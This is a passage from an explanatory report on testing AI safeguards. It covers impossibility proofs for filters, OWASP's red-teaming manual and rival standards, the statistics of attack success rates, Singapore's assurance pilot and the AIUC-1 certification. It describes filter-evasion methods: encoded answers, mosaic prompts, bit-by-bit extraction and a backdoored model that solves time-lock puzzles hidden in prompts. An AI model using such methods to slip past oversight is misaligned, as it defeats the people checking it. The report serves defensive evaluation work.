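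These results assume unlimited time and memory, and Glukhov and colleagues concede that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers. If a program has a time limit, a filter can always find the right answer by running the program for the full time. Pérez-Acle proves that a filter that is always right can't be much faster in the worst case. The proof uses a program that runs the filter on its own code and then does the opposite of what the filter predicted.

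Such programs are rare unless someone builds them deliberately, as Pérez-Acle found in simulations with 2.2 million random programs. An operator can also run the code in an isolated environment that blocks the forbidden action, which removes the need to predict whether the program will attempt it.

### Encoded answers and harmless parts

Glukhov and colleagues prove another result for outputs of limited length. They assume that the model can apply any reversible transformation the user describes, such as a cipher, to its answer. The filter can check only the answer and has no information about which transformations the user can reverse. It must also forbid encoded versions of forbidden texts. For any harmless-looking answer, some transformation turns a forbidden text into that answer, so the filter must forbid either everything or nothing.

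The conclusion follows, but the standard is so strict that a filter would have to block a remark about the weather because it might be code for something else. In practice, a filter that reads the user's prompt may detect the instruction to encode the answer, and Anthropic's input classifier blocks such requests. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't cover filters that consider inputs and outputs together.

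Those filters remain vulnerable to what the researchers call mosaic prompts, in which a user asks for harmless parts in separate conversations and assembles them into a harmful whole. Malicious software, for instance, can consist largely of functions that also have legitimate uses, so a filter that checks one conversation at a time may have no reason to block a request for any of them. However, the attacker has to know how the parts fit together. A model that can output every letter of the alphabet doesn't reveal a forbidden text, because only someone who already knows the text could put the letters in the right order.

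Glukhov and colleagues show that even if a filter permits only two different outputs, a user could extract a forbidden text one bit at a time, provided that the model follows the user's instructions perfectly and no input filter blocks them. At eight bits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 queries. A limit of 100 queries a day would make the extraction take 80 days, which would give the operator time to notice.

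The researchers therefore recommend treating harmful output as a computer security problem, with access controls and user monitoring. A provider could also approve every input and output in advance and check all their combinations, but this might be unreasonably expensive and would make the model much less useful.

### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Most guard models use far less computing power than the model they protect. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this is unavoidable, because a developer with an equally powerful filter could use it in place of the untrusted model. Their main theorem relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve.

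In the puzzle they use, n is the product of two large secret primes, p and q, and the solution is:

r^(2^t) mod n

Here "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Cryptographers assume that anyone who doesn't know the primes has to start with r and square t times in sequence, taking the remainder each time, and that extra processors don't help. The creator knows the primes, so they can first replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). With p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, a solver squares ten times and gets 16. The creator divides 2^10, or 1,024, by 60, keeps the remainder 4, and calculates 2^4 = 16. The shortcut is quick even when t is in the billions.

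An attacker can encrypt a forbidden request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key. Language models choose words partly by using random numbers, so the attacker has one generate an ordinary-looking prompt with the puzzle and the encrypted request in place of those numbers. A model built for this purpose recovers the numbers from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and follows it. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't tell the prompt from an innocent one. The proof also requires innocent prompts to be varied enough that the attacker's prompt doesn't stand out.

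Ball and colleagues prove related results for other filters. In the table, an "efficient" filter is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

| What the filter checks | What the model does | Assumption | Filters that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Solves hidden puzzles | Time-lock puzzles exist | Those much faster than the model |
| Prompts | Shares a secret key with the attacker | One-way functions (easy to compute, hard to reverse) exist | All efficient filters |
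| Prompts | Has a public key, which the filter also knows | Public-key encryption exists | All efficient filters |
| Prompts and answers | Hides harmful content in its answers | Time-lock puzzles exist | All efficient filters, even some slower than the model |

The theorems show that such models can exist, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may behave in a contrived way. An ordinary chatbot isn't built to look for puzzles hidden in its prompts, so the results don't show that any particular product has this weakness. The researchers reply that artificial-looking flaws have led to real attacks, including the theft of over $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. Their results matter most to a customer who doesn't trust the model's developer, since a developer could deliberately build in such a back door.

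The result on filtering answers applies only where harm is hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. They grant that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Quanta Magazine's headline, *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), leaves out these conditions.

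Ball and colleagues conclude that filters without access to a model's internals can't make the model safe. This is an argument for designs such as the linear probe in Anthropic's final system, which reads the model's activations, though the theorems don't show that a probe would catch these attacks.

### How hard an attack is to find

A proof that an attack exists doesn't show how hard the attack is to find. Vassilev points out that his proof doesn't give attackers a method. Suppose one prompt in a hundred breaks one chatbot and one in a trillion breaks another. Attacks exist on both, but someone trying a million random prompts a day would usually break the first within a minute and need about 2,700 years on average to break the second.

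Real attackers don't choose prompts at random, so the only way to estimate how much effort an attack takes is to have capable people or software try. Successful searches in the twelve-defence study often took few queries, while Anthropic's final system required far more effort from its testers. An existence theorem shows only that a successful prompt exists, so it can't be used to measure this difference in effort.

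A tester should refuse to certify that no attack exists, and the fact that a finite number of failed attempts can't rule one out is reason enough. A vendor can't excuse a weak filter by saying that, in theory, every filter has some flaw.

NIST relays Vassilev's advice that operators keep red teams searching for new attacks, update guardrails against what the teams find, and design systems to limit damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding new attacks take more resources than attackers have. Operators need measurements to tell whether they have achieved this, because Theorem 2 does not show it.

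The case for continued testing is just as strong without the theorem, because models change and attackers learn from their failures. Each update also needs a test with harmless requests, since a new rule may block some of them. NIST doesn't discuss this drawback in its announcement.

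## OWASP's red-teaming manual and the lack of an agreed test method

NIST advises operators to keep attacking their own systems, but testers have no agreed method for doing so. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, set out best practices for AI evaluation but excluded red-teaming and the interpretation of results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invites comments on a draft guide, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

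OWASP, the software security foundation, published its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* on 20 October 2026. The manual is one of the more detailed attempts at a common method, and it explains how to carry out a test from start to finish. It is more practical than OWASP's general guide to red-teaming, published in January 2025. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, that guide recommended testing from the viewpoints of both the attacker and the people a system affects.

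### The manual's eight phases

NeuralTrust (2026) described each phase when OWASP released a draft of the manual for comment in July. NeuralTrust helped write the manual, and the appendix includes one of its attack techniques. OWASP's summary of the final version lists the same eight phases, though the details may have changed. NeuralTrust describes activities more than documents, so some entries in the last column are inferences.

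| Phase | What the tester does | What the tester should have at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Sets objectives, assembles a team and agrees the rules of engagement | A written scope |
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target's design, behaviour and defences | A profile of the target, including the likely model family |
| Attack surface mapping | Charts every point where someone can reach or influence the system | A map of data flows, trust boundaries and guardrails, and a test plan |
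| Exploitation | Attacks the system | Confirmed attacks, grouped by the harm they aim at |
| Persistence | Checks whether a compromise outlasts the session or leads to restricted actions | Findings on the agent's memory, tools and permissions |
| Impact assessment | Measures the consequences of each attack | A list of exposed data, an estimate of how far damage could spread, and a severity rating |
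| Reporting | Scores the results | Metrics, and reports for executives, engineers and compliance staff |
| Remediation | Passes the attacks on to the client's defenders | A detection rule and a regression test for each confirmed attack |

A regression test repeats the trigger of an old fault after every change to the software, to check that the fault has not returned.

The same eight phases apply to models, applications and agents, but the work differs. Testing a bare model falls mostly in the exploitation phase, which covers jailbreaks, poisoned training data and attempts to copy the model through its answers. An application adds documents that an attacker could poison. An agent adds memory and tools, and the persistence phase matters most for agents. In the earlier example of the hostile supplier, a tester would first check whether text in the offer can make the agent email a file, then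 whether the instruction stays in the agent's memory and affects another employee the following day.

The mapping phase resembles the threat model that Trail of Bits drew up before it attacked Perplexity's browser. Mapping might also have shown how to bypass Eurostar's guardrail.

### Reproducible results and the question of when to stop

OWASP says the manual emphasises reproducible findings. NeuralTrust lists the draft's metrics as attack success rate, recall, false positive rate and pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds (garak calls this hit@k). Recall and false positive rate describe a detector, so testers are apparently meant to measure guardrails or graders as well as count successful attacks.

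Because a model's replies vary, reproducing a finding means getting a similar success rate, and the counts can still differ a lot. If an attack works 3% of the time, one tester could easily see one success in 100 attempts and another could see six.

Neither OWASP's summary nor NeuralTrust's account mentions a minimum number of attempts, a pass mark or a rule for when to stop. Two teams could therefore complete all eight phases, one with 50 attempts and the other with 50,000, and both could say they had followed the manual.

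The stopping rule also affects the reported success rate. If a tester attacks until the first success, on attempt N, and reports a rate of 1/N, the reported rate averages −p ln p / (1 − p), where p is the true rate. For p = 3%, that is about 11%, more than three times the true rate. A tester who fixes the number of attempts during planning avoids this error.

### The main alternatives

OWASP also publishes the *AI Testing Guide*, which reached version 1.0 in November 2025, according to Srivastava in *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*. The red-teaming manual describes a whole engagement, while the guide is a collection of 32 tests from which a team can choose: 14 for applications, seven for models, six for infrastructure and five for data. OWASP classes the guide as an incubator project, its label for early-stage work.

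NIST has two relevant drafts. AI 800-2 covers automated benchmarks for language models. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces the other, AI 200-2, which sets out four stages for designing an assessment to suit an organisation's own purposes. The comment period for AI 200-2 closed on 6 October.

Other bodies have produced their own guides, benchmarks and standards. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published a guide to red-teaming agents in May 2025 that covers 12 categories of threat, such as hijacked permissions and manipulated memory. MLCommons released version 0.5 of a jailbreak benchmark that October. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a technical specification on testing AI systems, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, and in 2025 were still developing a companion part on red-teaming. The European standards body ETSI includes testing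 requirements in its standard for the security of AI systems, EN 304 223. Newer editions of these may exist.

| Document | Status | Unit of test | Threat model | Attempt budget | Success criterion | Pass mark | Reporting duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP manual | Guidance, October 2026 | An engagement against a model, application or agent | Drawn up for each target | None mentioned | A confirmed attack, rated by impact | None mentioned | Voluntary, with reports for three audiences |
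| OWASP AI Testing Guide | Guidance, November 2025 | One of 32 tests | Varies by test | Tester decides | Varies by test | None overall | Voluntary |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft, 2026 | A model on a benchmark | Depends on the benchmark | Evaluator decides | The benchmark's scoring rule | None | Voluntary |
| NIST AI 200-2 | Draft, August 2026 | An AI system in its organisation's use | Organisation decides | Organisation decides | Organisation decides | Organisation decides | Voluntary |
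| Cloud Security Alliance guide | Guidance, May 2025 | An agent with its tools and memory | 12 categories of threat | Tester decides | Varies by threat | None | Voluntary |
| MLCommons jailbreak benchmark | Benchmark, version 0.5, October 2025 | A model's reply to a prompt | A user with known jailbreaks | Fixed by the prompt set | The reply breaks the safety policy | None | MLCommons publishes results |
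| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Technical specification, 2025 | An AI system or component | Depends on the risks | Organisation decides | Organisation decides | Organisation decides | Test documentation |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | European standard | An organisation's security practices for AI | Organisation must analyse threats | None | Organisation meets the requirement | All mandatory requirements | Developers should share findings with operators |

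Only the MLCommons benchmark fixes the attacks and the number of attempts in advance, which makes its results the easiest to compare. However, it tests models but not the logins, documents and tools around them. Its main figure is the drop in a model's safety score under attack. A model that falls from 95% to 80% has a larger drop than one that falls from 60% to 55%, but it is still much safer. Readers therefore need both scores, as they do with Young's gaps.

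ETSI's standard comes closest to setting a pass mark, but its requirements apply to the organisation's practices. A company could meet the requirement to test before deployment even if the test showed that its chatbot was easy to break. None of the documents gives an attack success rate above which a system is unfit for use. That may be sensible, because a 3% rate would be alarming for leaked medical records but trivial for mild rudeness.

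### What "mapped to" a catalogue means

Vendors often describe their tests as "mapped to" MITRE ATLAS or the OWASP Top 10. ATLAS, from the US non-profit MITRE, is a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems, each with its own code. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications is a ranked list of risks. Neither specifies how many attempts a test should include or how to grade the results. A vendor can therefore map a test to LLM01, OWASP's code for prompt injection, whether it consists of one well-known injection or a month of adaptive attacks.

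A high rank doesn't mean that a given system is vulnerable either. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) explains that practitioners' votes determined 75% of this year's ranking, and data on 6,639 recorded incidents determined the other 25%. Prompt injection came first again, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that it would have missed the top ten on incident data alone. OWASP says few clean cases reach public databases because teams work so hard to prevent injection. This is plausible, but the incident data can't confirm it, because the count would also be low if injection were simply rare.

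The codes also change meaning between editions. In an account of the list by Respan, a vendor, LLM06 was excessive agency in 2025 and is unbounded consumption, the exhaustion of computing resources or money, in 2026. Dreadnode's *Goal Categories*, the documentation of a commercial testing tool, tags content policy violations as LLM02, which is the disclosure of sensitive information in the current list. The tag may follow the 2023 edition, where LLM02 was insecure output handling. For its separate AI security verification standard, OWASP tells writers to include the version number in every reference, and it locks each version once it is published. A test report that cites the Top 10 should likewise name the edition.

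OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) links 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks, including the EU AI Act. Compliance staff can use it to find which rules relate to a known vulnerability. A vendor could also use it to list many frameworks beside a single test without doing more testing. OWASP warns buyers about vague claims of "complete coverage" and about vendors that pass off stock jailbreak collections as original work, according to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026).

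### One leak under two documents

Suppose a company's support agent discloses another customer's record in 3 of 100 attempts.

A tester who follows OWASP's manual would record 3 successes in 100 attempts as an attack success rate of 3%. From the same data, the tester could calculate pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For ten attempts it is 1 − C(97, 10) / C(100, 10), or about 27%. In the impact phase, the tester would establish whether an attacker can choose the victim, how many records the attacker can reach and what they contain, and then rate the severity. The tester would also give the client a detection rule and a regression test.

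In the AI Testing Guide, the finding fits best under AITG-APP-03, the test for sensitive data leaks. One leak is enough to show the fault, so the tester would probably record a failed test whether the agent leaked three times or 60. The finding could also go under AITG-APP-02 if hostile text in a document caused the leak, or under AITG-APP-06 if the agent exceeded its authority. The guide sorts tests by kind of fault, and the tester would probably have to get a severity rating elsewhere.

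The manual's record is more useful for deciding how urgent the repair is, but the guide's record is easier to check against a list of required tests, so a client could reasonably ask for both.

The guide may have the better grading method, though. Practical DevSecOps, a training company, attributes to it the technique of planting unique strings in training data and looking for them in the model's output. The company in the example could also plant invented customers in its database. If an invented customer's reference number appeared in someone else's chat, testers could tell that the attack had worked without using a language model to judge it. The number would prove that the agent had disclosed a record, but not that the model had memorised its training data, because the agent can look records up.

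Both records also need to state whether the tester sent one prompt 100 times or 100 different prompts once each. Three leaks from one repeated prompt suggest an attack that works occasionally, while three leaks from 100 different prompts might mean that three of them work every time. An attacker who knows one of those three would need only one attempt. In AI 800-3, published in February 2026, NIST recommends statistical models that can separate differences between test items from random variation, and tries them on results from 22 language models. Its data come from ordinary benchmarks, but the same distinction matters for attacks.

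The small sample also makes the estimate imprecise. If the 100 attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%. An attacker with ten attempts would then have between a 6% and a 59% chance of obtaining a record.

### Testing the repair

Unlike a conventional regression test, this one has to send the attack many times. If the company's repair did nothing, a test that sends the attack once will still pass 97% of the time, and one that sends it 30 times will pass 40% of the time (0.97^30). For a 95% chance of catching the failed repair, the client needs 99 attempts after every update.

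A deterministic repair makes this easier. If the company changes the lookup tool to return only the logged-in customer's record, a tester can call the tool directly with another customer's number and check whether it rejects the request. The model's randomness then doesn't affect the result.

### Where severity scores fit badly

Security teams usually rate faults with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives a number from 0 to 10. Version 3.1, still in wide use, makes the arithmetic easy to follow. In the simplest case the score is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place:

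Exploitability = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

Impact = 6.42 × I

V is the route of attack, C is its complexity, P is the privileges it requires and U is whether it needs a victim's help. If an attack exposes data but changes nothing, I is 0.56 for a high loss of confidentiality and 0.22 for a low one. In the example, the attacker is a logged-in customer on the internet who needs nobody's help, so V = 0.85, P = 0.62 and U = 0.85. C is 0.77 for low complexity and 0.44 for high complexity.

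| Complexity of the attack | High loss of confidentiality | Low loss of confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| High | 5.3 | 3.1 |

Competent testers could defend any of these four scores. One might rate the complexity high because the attack depends on chance, while another might rate it low because sending a message 100 times takes no skill. Whether the loss is high depends on what the records contain and whether the attacker can choose among them. In CVSS, a score of 3.1 is "low" and the other three are "medium", so the choice of score could determine when the company repairs the fault.

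The formula has no option that distinguishes a 3% success rate from a 30% one. Version 4.0 has a separate entry for attacks that may need several launches, but it is also a yes-or-no choice. Testers would have to report attack success rates alongside the score.

CVSS also measures harm to a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. A jailbreak that produces instructions for a crime may harm none of these, in which case it scores zero. Rating such a jailbreak requires a different scale, like the one Anthropic drafted for cyber jailbreaks.

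Some testing tools rate severity by the kind of attack instead. In Dreadnode's documentation, a general jailbreak with a grader score of at least 0.9 is "High", and an attack that escalates over several turns is "Critical". The number of turns doesn't measure the damage, since a leaked customer record is equally serious after one message or ten. The grader's score is also a poor guide to damage, because it reflects the grader's confidence or its rating of the reply.

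OWASP's guide to responding to AI incidents (2025) has a severity matrix and a separate step for working out how far the damage reaches. Testers could similarly report the success rate and possible damage of each finding separately. Readers can't tell from a combined number which of the two made a finding serious, and the repair may depend on that. A company can limit damage by removing a tool, but it may have to change a filter or the model to lower the success rate.

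### Where the documents agree

The documents mostly agree on the order of work. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) divides red-teaming into planning, attack, and reporting with plans for improvement. OWASP's manual splits these stages into smaller steps. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* also starts with objectives and scope, then has testers study the system and identify threats before designing attacks. ETSI also requires a threat analysis.

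The guides also agree that testing the model alone is not enough for a deployed product. Japan AISI's guide has testers start with individual prompts and work up to the entire system, and the Cloud Security Alliance's guide focuses on what agents can do with their tools. OWASP's criteria for choosing a vendor list examining only the model's output as a fault. They also say that a person should verify every severe finding, which is sensible given how often automatic graders are wrong.

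The sources also agree on repair and retesting. OWASP AI Exchange includes a retest of fixes, and the manual turns successful attacks into regression tests. SC Media recommends recording a system's behaviour at deployment and attacking it again periodically, because its defences may weaken as the model or its use changes. The sources disagree mainly about how many attempts to make, which graders to trust and what rate a client should accept.

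### Whether to standardise now

Published success rates cannot be compared because tests differ in their number of attempts, graders and system prompts. A standard could set all three, which would let buyers compare reports. NeuralTrust says a shared method means that organisations "no longer have to invent their testing approach from scratch". It sells security products and gains from a larger market for testing, but small companies without specialists would benefit too. Even a standard that specified only what a report must contain would make omissions obvious. F5 could still advertise a block rate of 98.36%, but readers would see that it had left the results for harmless traffic blank. AMTSO already has disclosure rules for product tests.

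If vendors were tested on a fixed set of attacks, they would train their products on it, as Young suspects the makers of guard models did with public prompts, and scores would rise faster than security. The attacks would also become outdated quickly. OWASP has published three editions of its Top 10, and excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the latest, as companies gave more power to agents. A fixed set would also overlook differences between applications. ANSI (2026), the US national standards institute, presents NIST's AI 200-2 as an alternative to "one-size-fits-all tests".

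Hidden test data would reduce the first problem. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes a NIST programme that tests models on data their developers have never seen. The programme starts with image analysis, but a laboratory could keep a set of attacks secret in the same way. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST intends the results to be more rigorous than those of public benchmarks. However, outsiders can't find errors in an answer key they can't read, and such errors have turned up in several public benchmarks. A vendor who may submit a product many times can also learn from the scores which changes help, and hidden attacks become outdated just as public ones do.

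The objections to standard attacks are strong, but they apply much less to a standard form for recording tests. A vendor gains nothing by tuning a product to a form recording how many attempts the testers made, what they knew, when they stopped and how they graded the replies. The form could stay the same while the attacks changed every month. It would not make two tests equal, since one team may be better than another, but a reader could at least see when a comparison is plainly unfair.

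## How assurance providers scope and report AI tests

Without an agreed method, each testing firm has to settle with its client what to attack, how long to spend on it and what counts as a failure. In 2025 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, ran a pilot to see how firms do this in practice. The foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes how 17 organisations with AI applications ("deployers") worked with 16 specialist testing firms.

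### How the Singapore pilot worked

Some deployers and testers paired up on their own, and the foundation matched the rest. The tester had to be a separate organisation from the one that had built or deployed the application, and had to test the application itself, not just the underlying model or the company's paperwork. Sixteen of the 17 applications were already in use, seven of them with a limited group of users.

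The foundation and IMDA did not ask to see the test results, so the pilot shows very little about how safe these 17 applications were. It is still good evidence of how companies test AI applications.

Each deployer first ranked its risks. Accuracy and robustness ranked highest, followed by compliance with industry rules and by harmful content. Security and improper disclosure of data ranked near the bottom, perhaps because 12 of the applications served only the deployer's own staff. These choices limit what the results can show, since testers had no reason to look for a risk that the deployer had left out.

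The deployer and tester then chose a measure for each risk. Measures with the same name can count different things, which complicated the choice. A "faithfulness" score, for example, may require that the application's documents support an answer, or only that they don't contradict it. If a chatbot gives a lounge's opening hours and the documents don't mention them, the answer fails under the first definition and passes under the second.

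Testers red-teamed seven of the 17 applications. Language models graded at least some of the replies for 13 or 14 of the 17 (the foundation gives both figures), and people usually checked a sample. Most testers used a few hundred test cases, and many engagements took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks.

Thirteen of the 17 pairs had trouble finding or creating suitable test data. Five struggled with slow or restricted connections to the application, and five with confidentiality rules, which sometimes kept testers from seeing the system prompt. Four could not see enough of what happened inside the application, and three got different results when they repeated a test.

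In a guest article in the foundation's report, Safeer Mohiuddin, co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI, writes that about 10,000 prompts are enough to catch a 0.01% failure with 99.99% confidence. This is a statistical mistake that would make a test look much stronger than it is. If each prompt independently has a 0.01% chance of failing, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 10,000 prompts is only 63% (1 − 0.9999^10,000). Reaching 99.99% takes about 92,000 prompts.

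### Changi Airport's chatbot

The operator of Singapore's Changi Airport had two firms test AskMax, a chatbot that answers travellers' questions. According to AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025), AskMax filters each question, searches the airport's documents, has a language model write an answer and checks the answer before sending it.

PRISM Eval, a Paris firm, tried to make the chatbot produce harmful content. Its software covers 17 categories of harm, and the airport chose six, including hate, illegal activities and violence. The test did not cover factual errors or the chatbot's internal components. The software sent about 27,000 prompts to a duplicate of the live system that developers keep for tests, and refined its attacks based on the replies. A language model scored each reply from −2 (complete refusal) to +4 (detailed harmful information), and a score of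 3 or more counted as a successful attack.

PRISM Eval measures robustness by the average number of steps its software needs to get an unwanted answer. This reflects an attacker's effort better than a plain success rate does, but an average can hide easy attacks. If half of the successful attacks took two steps and half took 200, the average would be 101.

The foundation notes that the industry has no accepted threshold for a "sufficiently robust" public service chatbot, so the airport judged the result against its own expectations. PRISM Eval also compared AskMax with bare language models, although a chatbot with filters and document search differs considerably from them.

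During the test, PRISM Eval upgraded its platform, which broke the existing scripts. The team rewrote them and tested the remaining categories through the new interface. Differences between categories tested before and after the upgrade might therefore come partly from the change of tool.

Guardrails AI, a San Francisco company, tested for invented facts, toxic language and refusals of legitimate questions. It generated about 100 simulated conversations for each topic from the airport's documents. One automated judge split every answer into claims and checked each claim against the documents. Two others checked for toxic language and needless refusals. Guardrails AI adjusted the judges three or four times until they matched the airport's criteria, and people then checked a sample of the verdicts.

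The foundation calls 100 conversations per topic a statistically robust sample. That is enough to find common faults, but a topic with no failures in 100 conversations could still have a failure rate of up to about 3%. The team also raised the test copy's query rate limits to finish in time, so the exercise did not test how well such limits protect the live chatbot.

### A customer service chatbot in Malaysia

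The second engagement had a much smaller budget. AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025) covers Assure.ai, a chatbot that the software company Fourtitude.ai sells to large businesses and government agencies. A guardrail checks each question before it reaches the chatbot's model, which is one of Anthropic's Claude models, and the answer must also meet the guardrail's rules. Fourtitude worried that a model trained overseas might offend racial, cultural or religious sensitivities in Malaysia, or break local laws on these matters.

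Fourtitude supplied 68 prompts on 34 sensitive topics. The testing firm AIDX applied ten attack methods to each prompt, which gave 680 adversarial cases. If all 680 attacks failed, the 3/n rule would put the upper bound on their success rate at about 0.4%. But attacks that start from the same prompt may succeed or fail together. If they always did, AIDX would have made only 68 independent attempts, and the bound would be about 4%.

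Software graded the replies, and experts reviewed only the high-risk ones with low safety scores. Such a review can remove false alarms, but it can't catch a harmful reply that the software scored as safe. The experts found that which answers were acceptable depended on local culture and law. AIDX found it hard to tell a proper refusal from an unhelpful one.

AIDX ran the same cases against the underlying model alone. This is a sensible comparison because it shows how much the application's safeguards add. In the published chart, the application does better than the model alone, but the figures are not the real ones.

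The work took about three weeks. AIDX accounted for 11 days of it: three for discussion and fixing the connection, one for the main test, one for a first analysis, three for designing and running extra tests, and three for the report. Attacks therefore ran on at most four of those days. AIDX promised to delete all test data and results at the end. Deletion protects the client's secrets, but unless Fourtitude kept a copy, nobody can regrade the replies later with a better grader.

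| | AskMax, tested by PRISM Eval | Assure.ai, tested by AIDX |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Staging copy of the chatbot | Chatbot reached through its programming interface |
| Model version | Not stated | Claude, version not stated |
| In scope | Six kinds of harmful content | Cultural, racial, religious and general safety |
| Out of scope | Factual errors, internal components | Accuracy, ease of use |
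| Attack attempts | About 27,000 | 680 |
| Effort | About 100 hours, plus a week from the chatbot's developer | About three weeks |
| Pass mark | No accepted threshold | None stated |
| Published result | No figures | Chart with disguised figures |

The missing model versions are a serious gap because someone who reads either case study a year later can't tell whether the chatbot still runs on the model the testers attacked.

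Another engagement in the pilot shows how including internal components in the scope helps testers find the cause of an error. AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes a tool at Changi General Hospital that extracts facts from colonoscopy reports, such as the number and size of polyps, and recommends when the patient should return. SoftServe, the tester, checked the final summary. It also compared the extracted facts with a doctor's and ran the extracted facts through the decision tree in the medical guidelines. If a recommendation is wrong, those two checks show whether the model misread the report or misapplied the guidelines. Simple scripts can do both, so neither check depends on a language model's judgement.

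### What followed the pilot

IMDA and AI Verify Foundation turned the pilot into a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. Deployers and testers now choose each other after commercial discussions, and the foundation expects them to finish the test and a case study within three months. The foundation says the Sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications by May 2026. The case studies are useful for learning how others test, but both deployers and testers benefit from a flattering account, and a deployer with an embarrassing result has a strong incentive to omit the figures.

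AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* shows that Fourtitude and Changi General Hospital returned for testing in 2026, each with a different tester than before. Different testers usually use different attacks and graders, which makes it hard to tell whether a system has improved. According to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, participants in the pilot had asked for standards that would lead two testers of the same system to the same result. In April 2026 Singapore proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which would cover benchmarking and red-teaming, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026).

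Participants had also asked for a way to recognise competent testers. On 14 October 2026 the foundation accredited the first five firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five had taken part in the pilot. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that the foundation accredits a firm for specific kinds of test, not for every type of AI system.

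The foundation examines a firm's technical ability, track record, finances and capacity. It charges no fee, so it has no financial reason to approve weak applicants. Firms must renew their accreditation every 12 months. In The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), Vulcan's co-founder, Alex Leung, said that many testers may simply run public sets of jailbreaks against a client's system. Accreditation could help buyers avoid such firms, but it can't show that an accredited firm tested thoroughly on a particular contract.

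Buyers could easily mistake other accreditations for this one. In 2026, CREST, an industry body for security testers, began accrediting "AI-enabled penetration testing". The scheme covers testers who use AI in their work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*, so a firm could earn the accreditation without having tested an AI system.

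On the day it announced the five firms, IMDA also released a guide to testing agents. In it, IMDA asks testers to examine everything an agent does during a task as well as the final answer. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents*, the things to check include which tools the agent used, what information it read, and whether it stayed within its permissions. To do this, testers need access to the agent's logs, which several deployers in the pilot could not or would not provide.

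### The usual limits of a test

AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* warns buyers about limits that apply to almost any commissioned test. A test covers a defined list of risks, and its result describes the system at the time of the evaluation. The result does not cover later updates, differences between the tested and deployed setups, or faults that arise from connections to other companies' systems. The buyer is still responsible for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

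These limits are reasonable, because no tester can vouch for software that doesn't exist yet, but they exclude a lot of risk. Suppose a company updates its chatbot every week, and each update has an independent 2% chance of introducing a serious fault. The chance that at least one update has introduced such a fault is about 23% three months after a perfect test (1 − 0.98^13), and about 65% after a year.

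A careful test scope lists the changes that would invalidate the results, such as a new model, a new tool or a different filter setting. The client can then order a short retest when one of them occurs instead of waiting for the next yearly test.

### AIUC-1, a certificate with insurance attached

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup. It has more than 50 requirements on subjects such as security, reliability and privacy. AIUC also tests agents against the standard and offers liability cover to the companies that sell the agents and to their customers (Insurance Journal, 2025).

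According to the audit firm Schellman, AIUC works with a company seeking the certificate to fix whatever falls short of the standard. AIUC then attacks the agent in production to test for prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe tool calls and other faults. Schellman examines the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms. Sensiba, another firm that offers these audits, says auditors also have to review production code, configuration and logs. This is an advantage over tests that examine only a chatbot's replies, because an auditor who reads the configuration can see whether a filter is switched on.

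Full audits are annual, but AIUC repeats its tests more often. Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI software for auditors and holds the certificate, says the process uses thousands of adversarial scenarios and tests the agent's behaviour at least quarterly. A company that updates its agent weekly would make about 13 updates between quarterly tests.

Before relying on the certificate, a buyer should ask what share of the attacks an agent may fail and whether AIUC adapts its attacks to each agent. With 5,000 attacks, a pass mark of 95% would allow 250 failures, which would be far more serious if they were leaked medical records than if they were rude replies. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, the listing for a podcast with AIUC and Schellman, mentions a 100-page audit report. Such a report could include both details, which a badge on a vendor's website leaves out.

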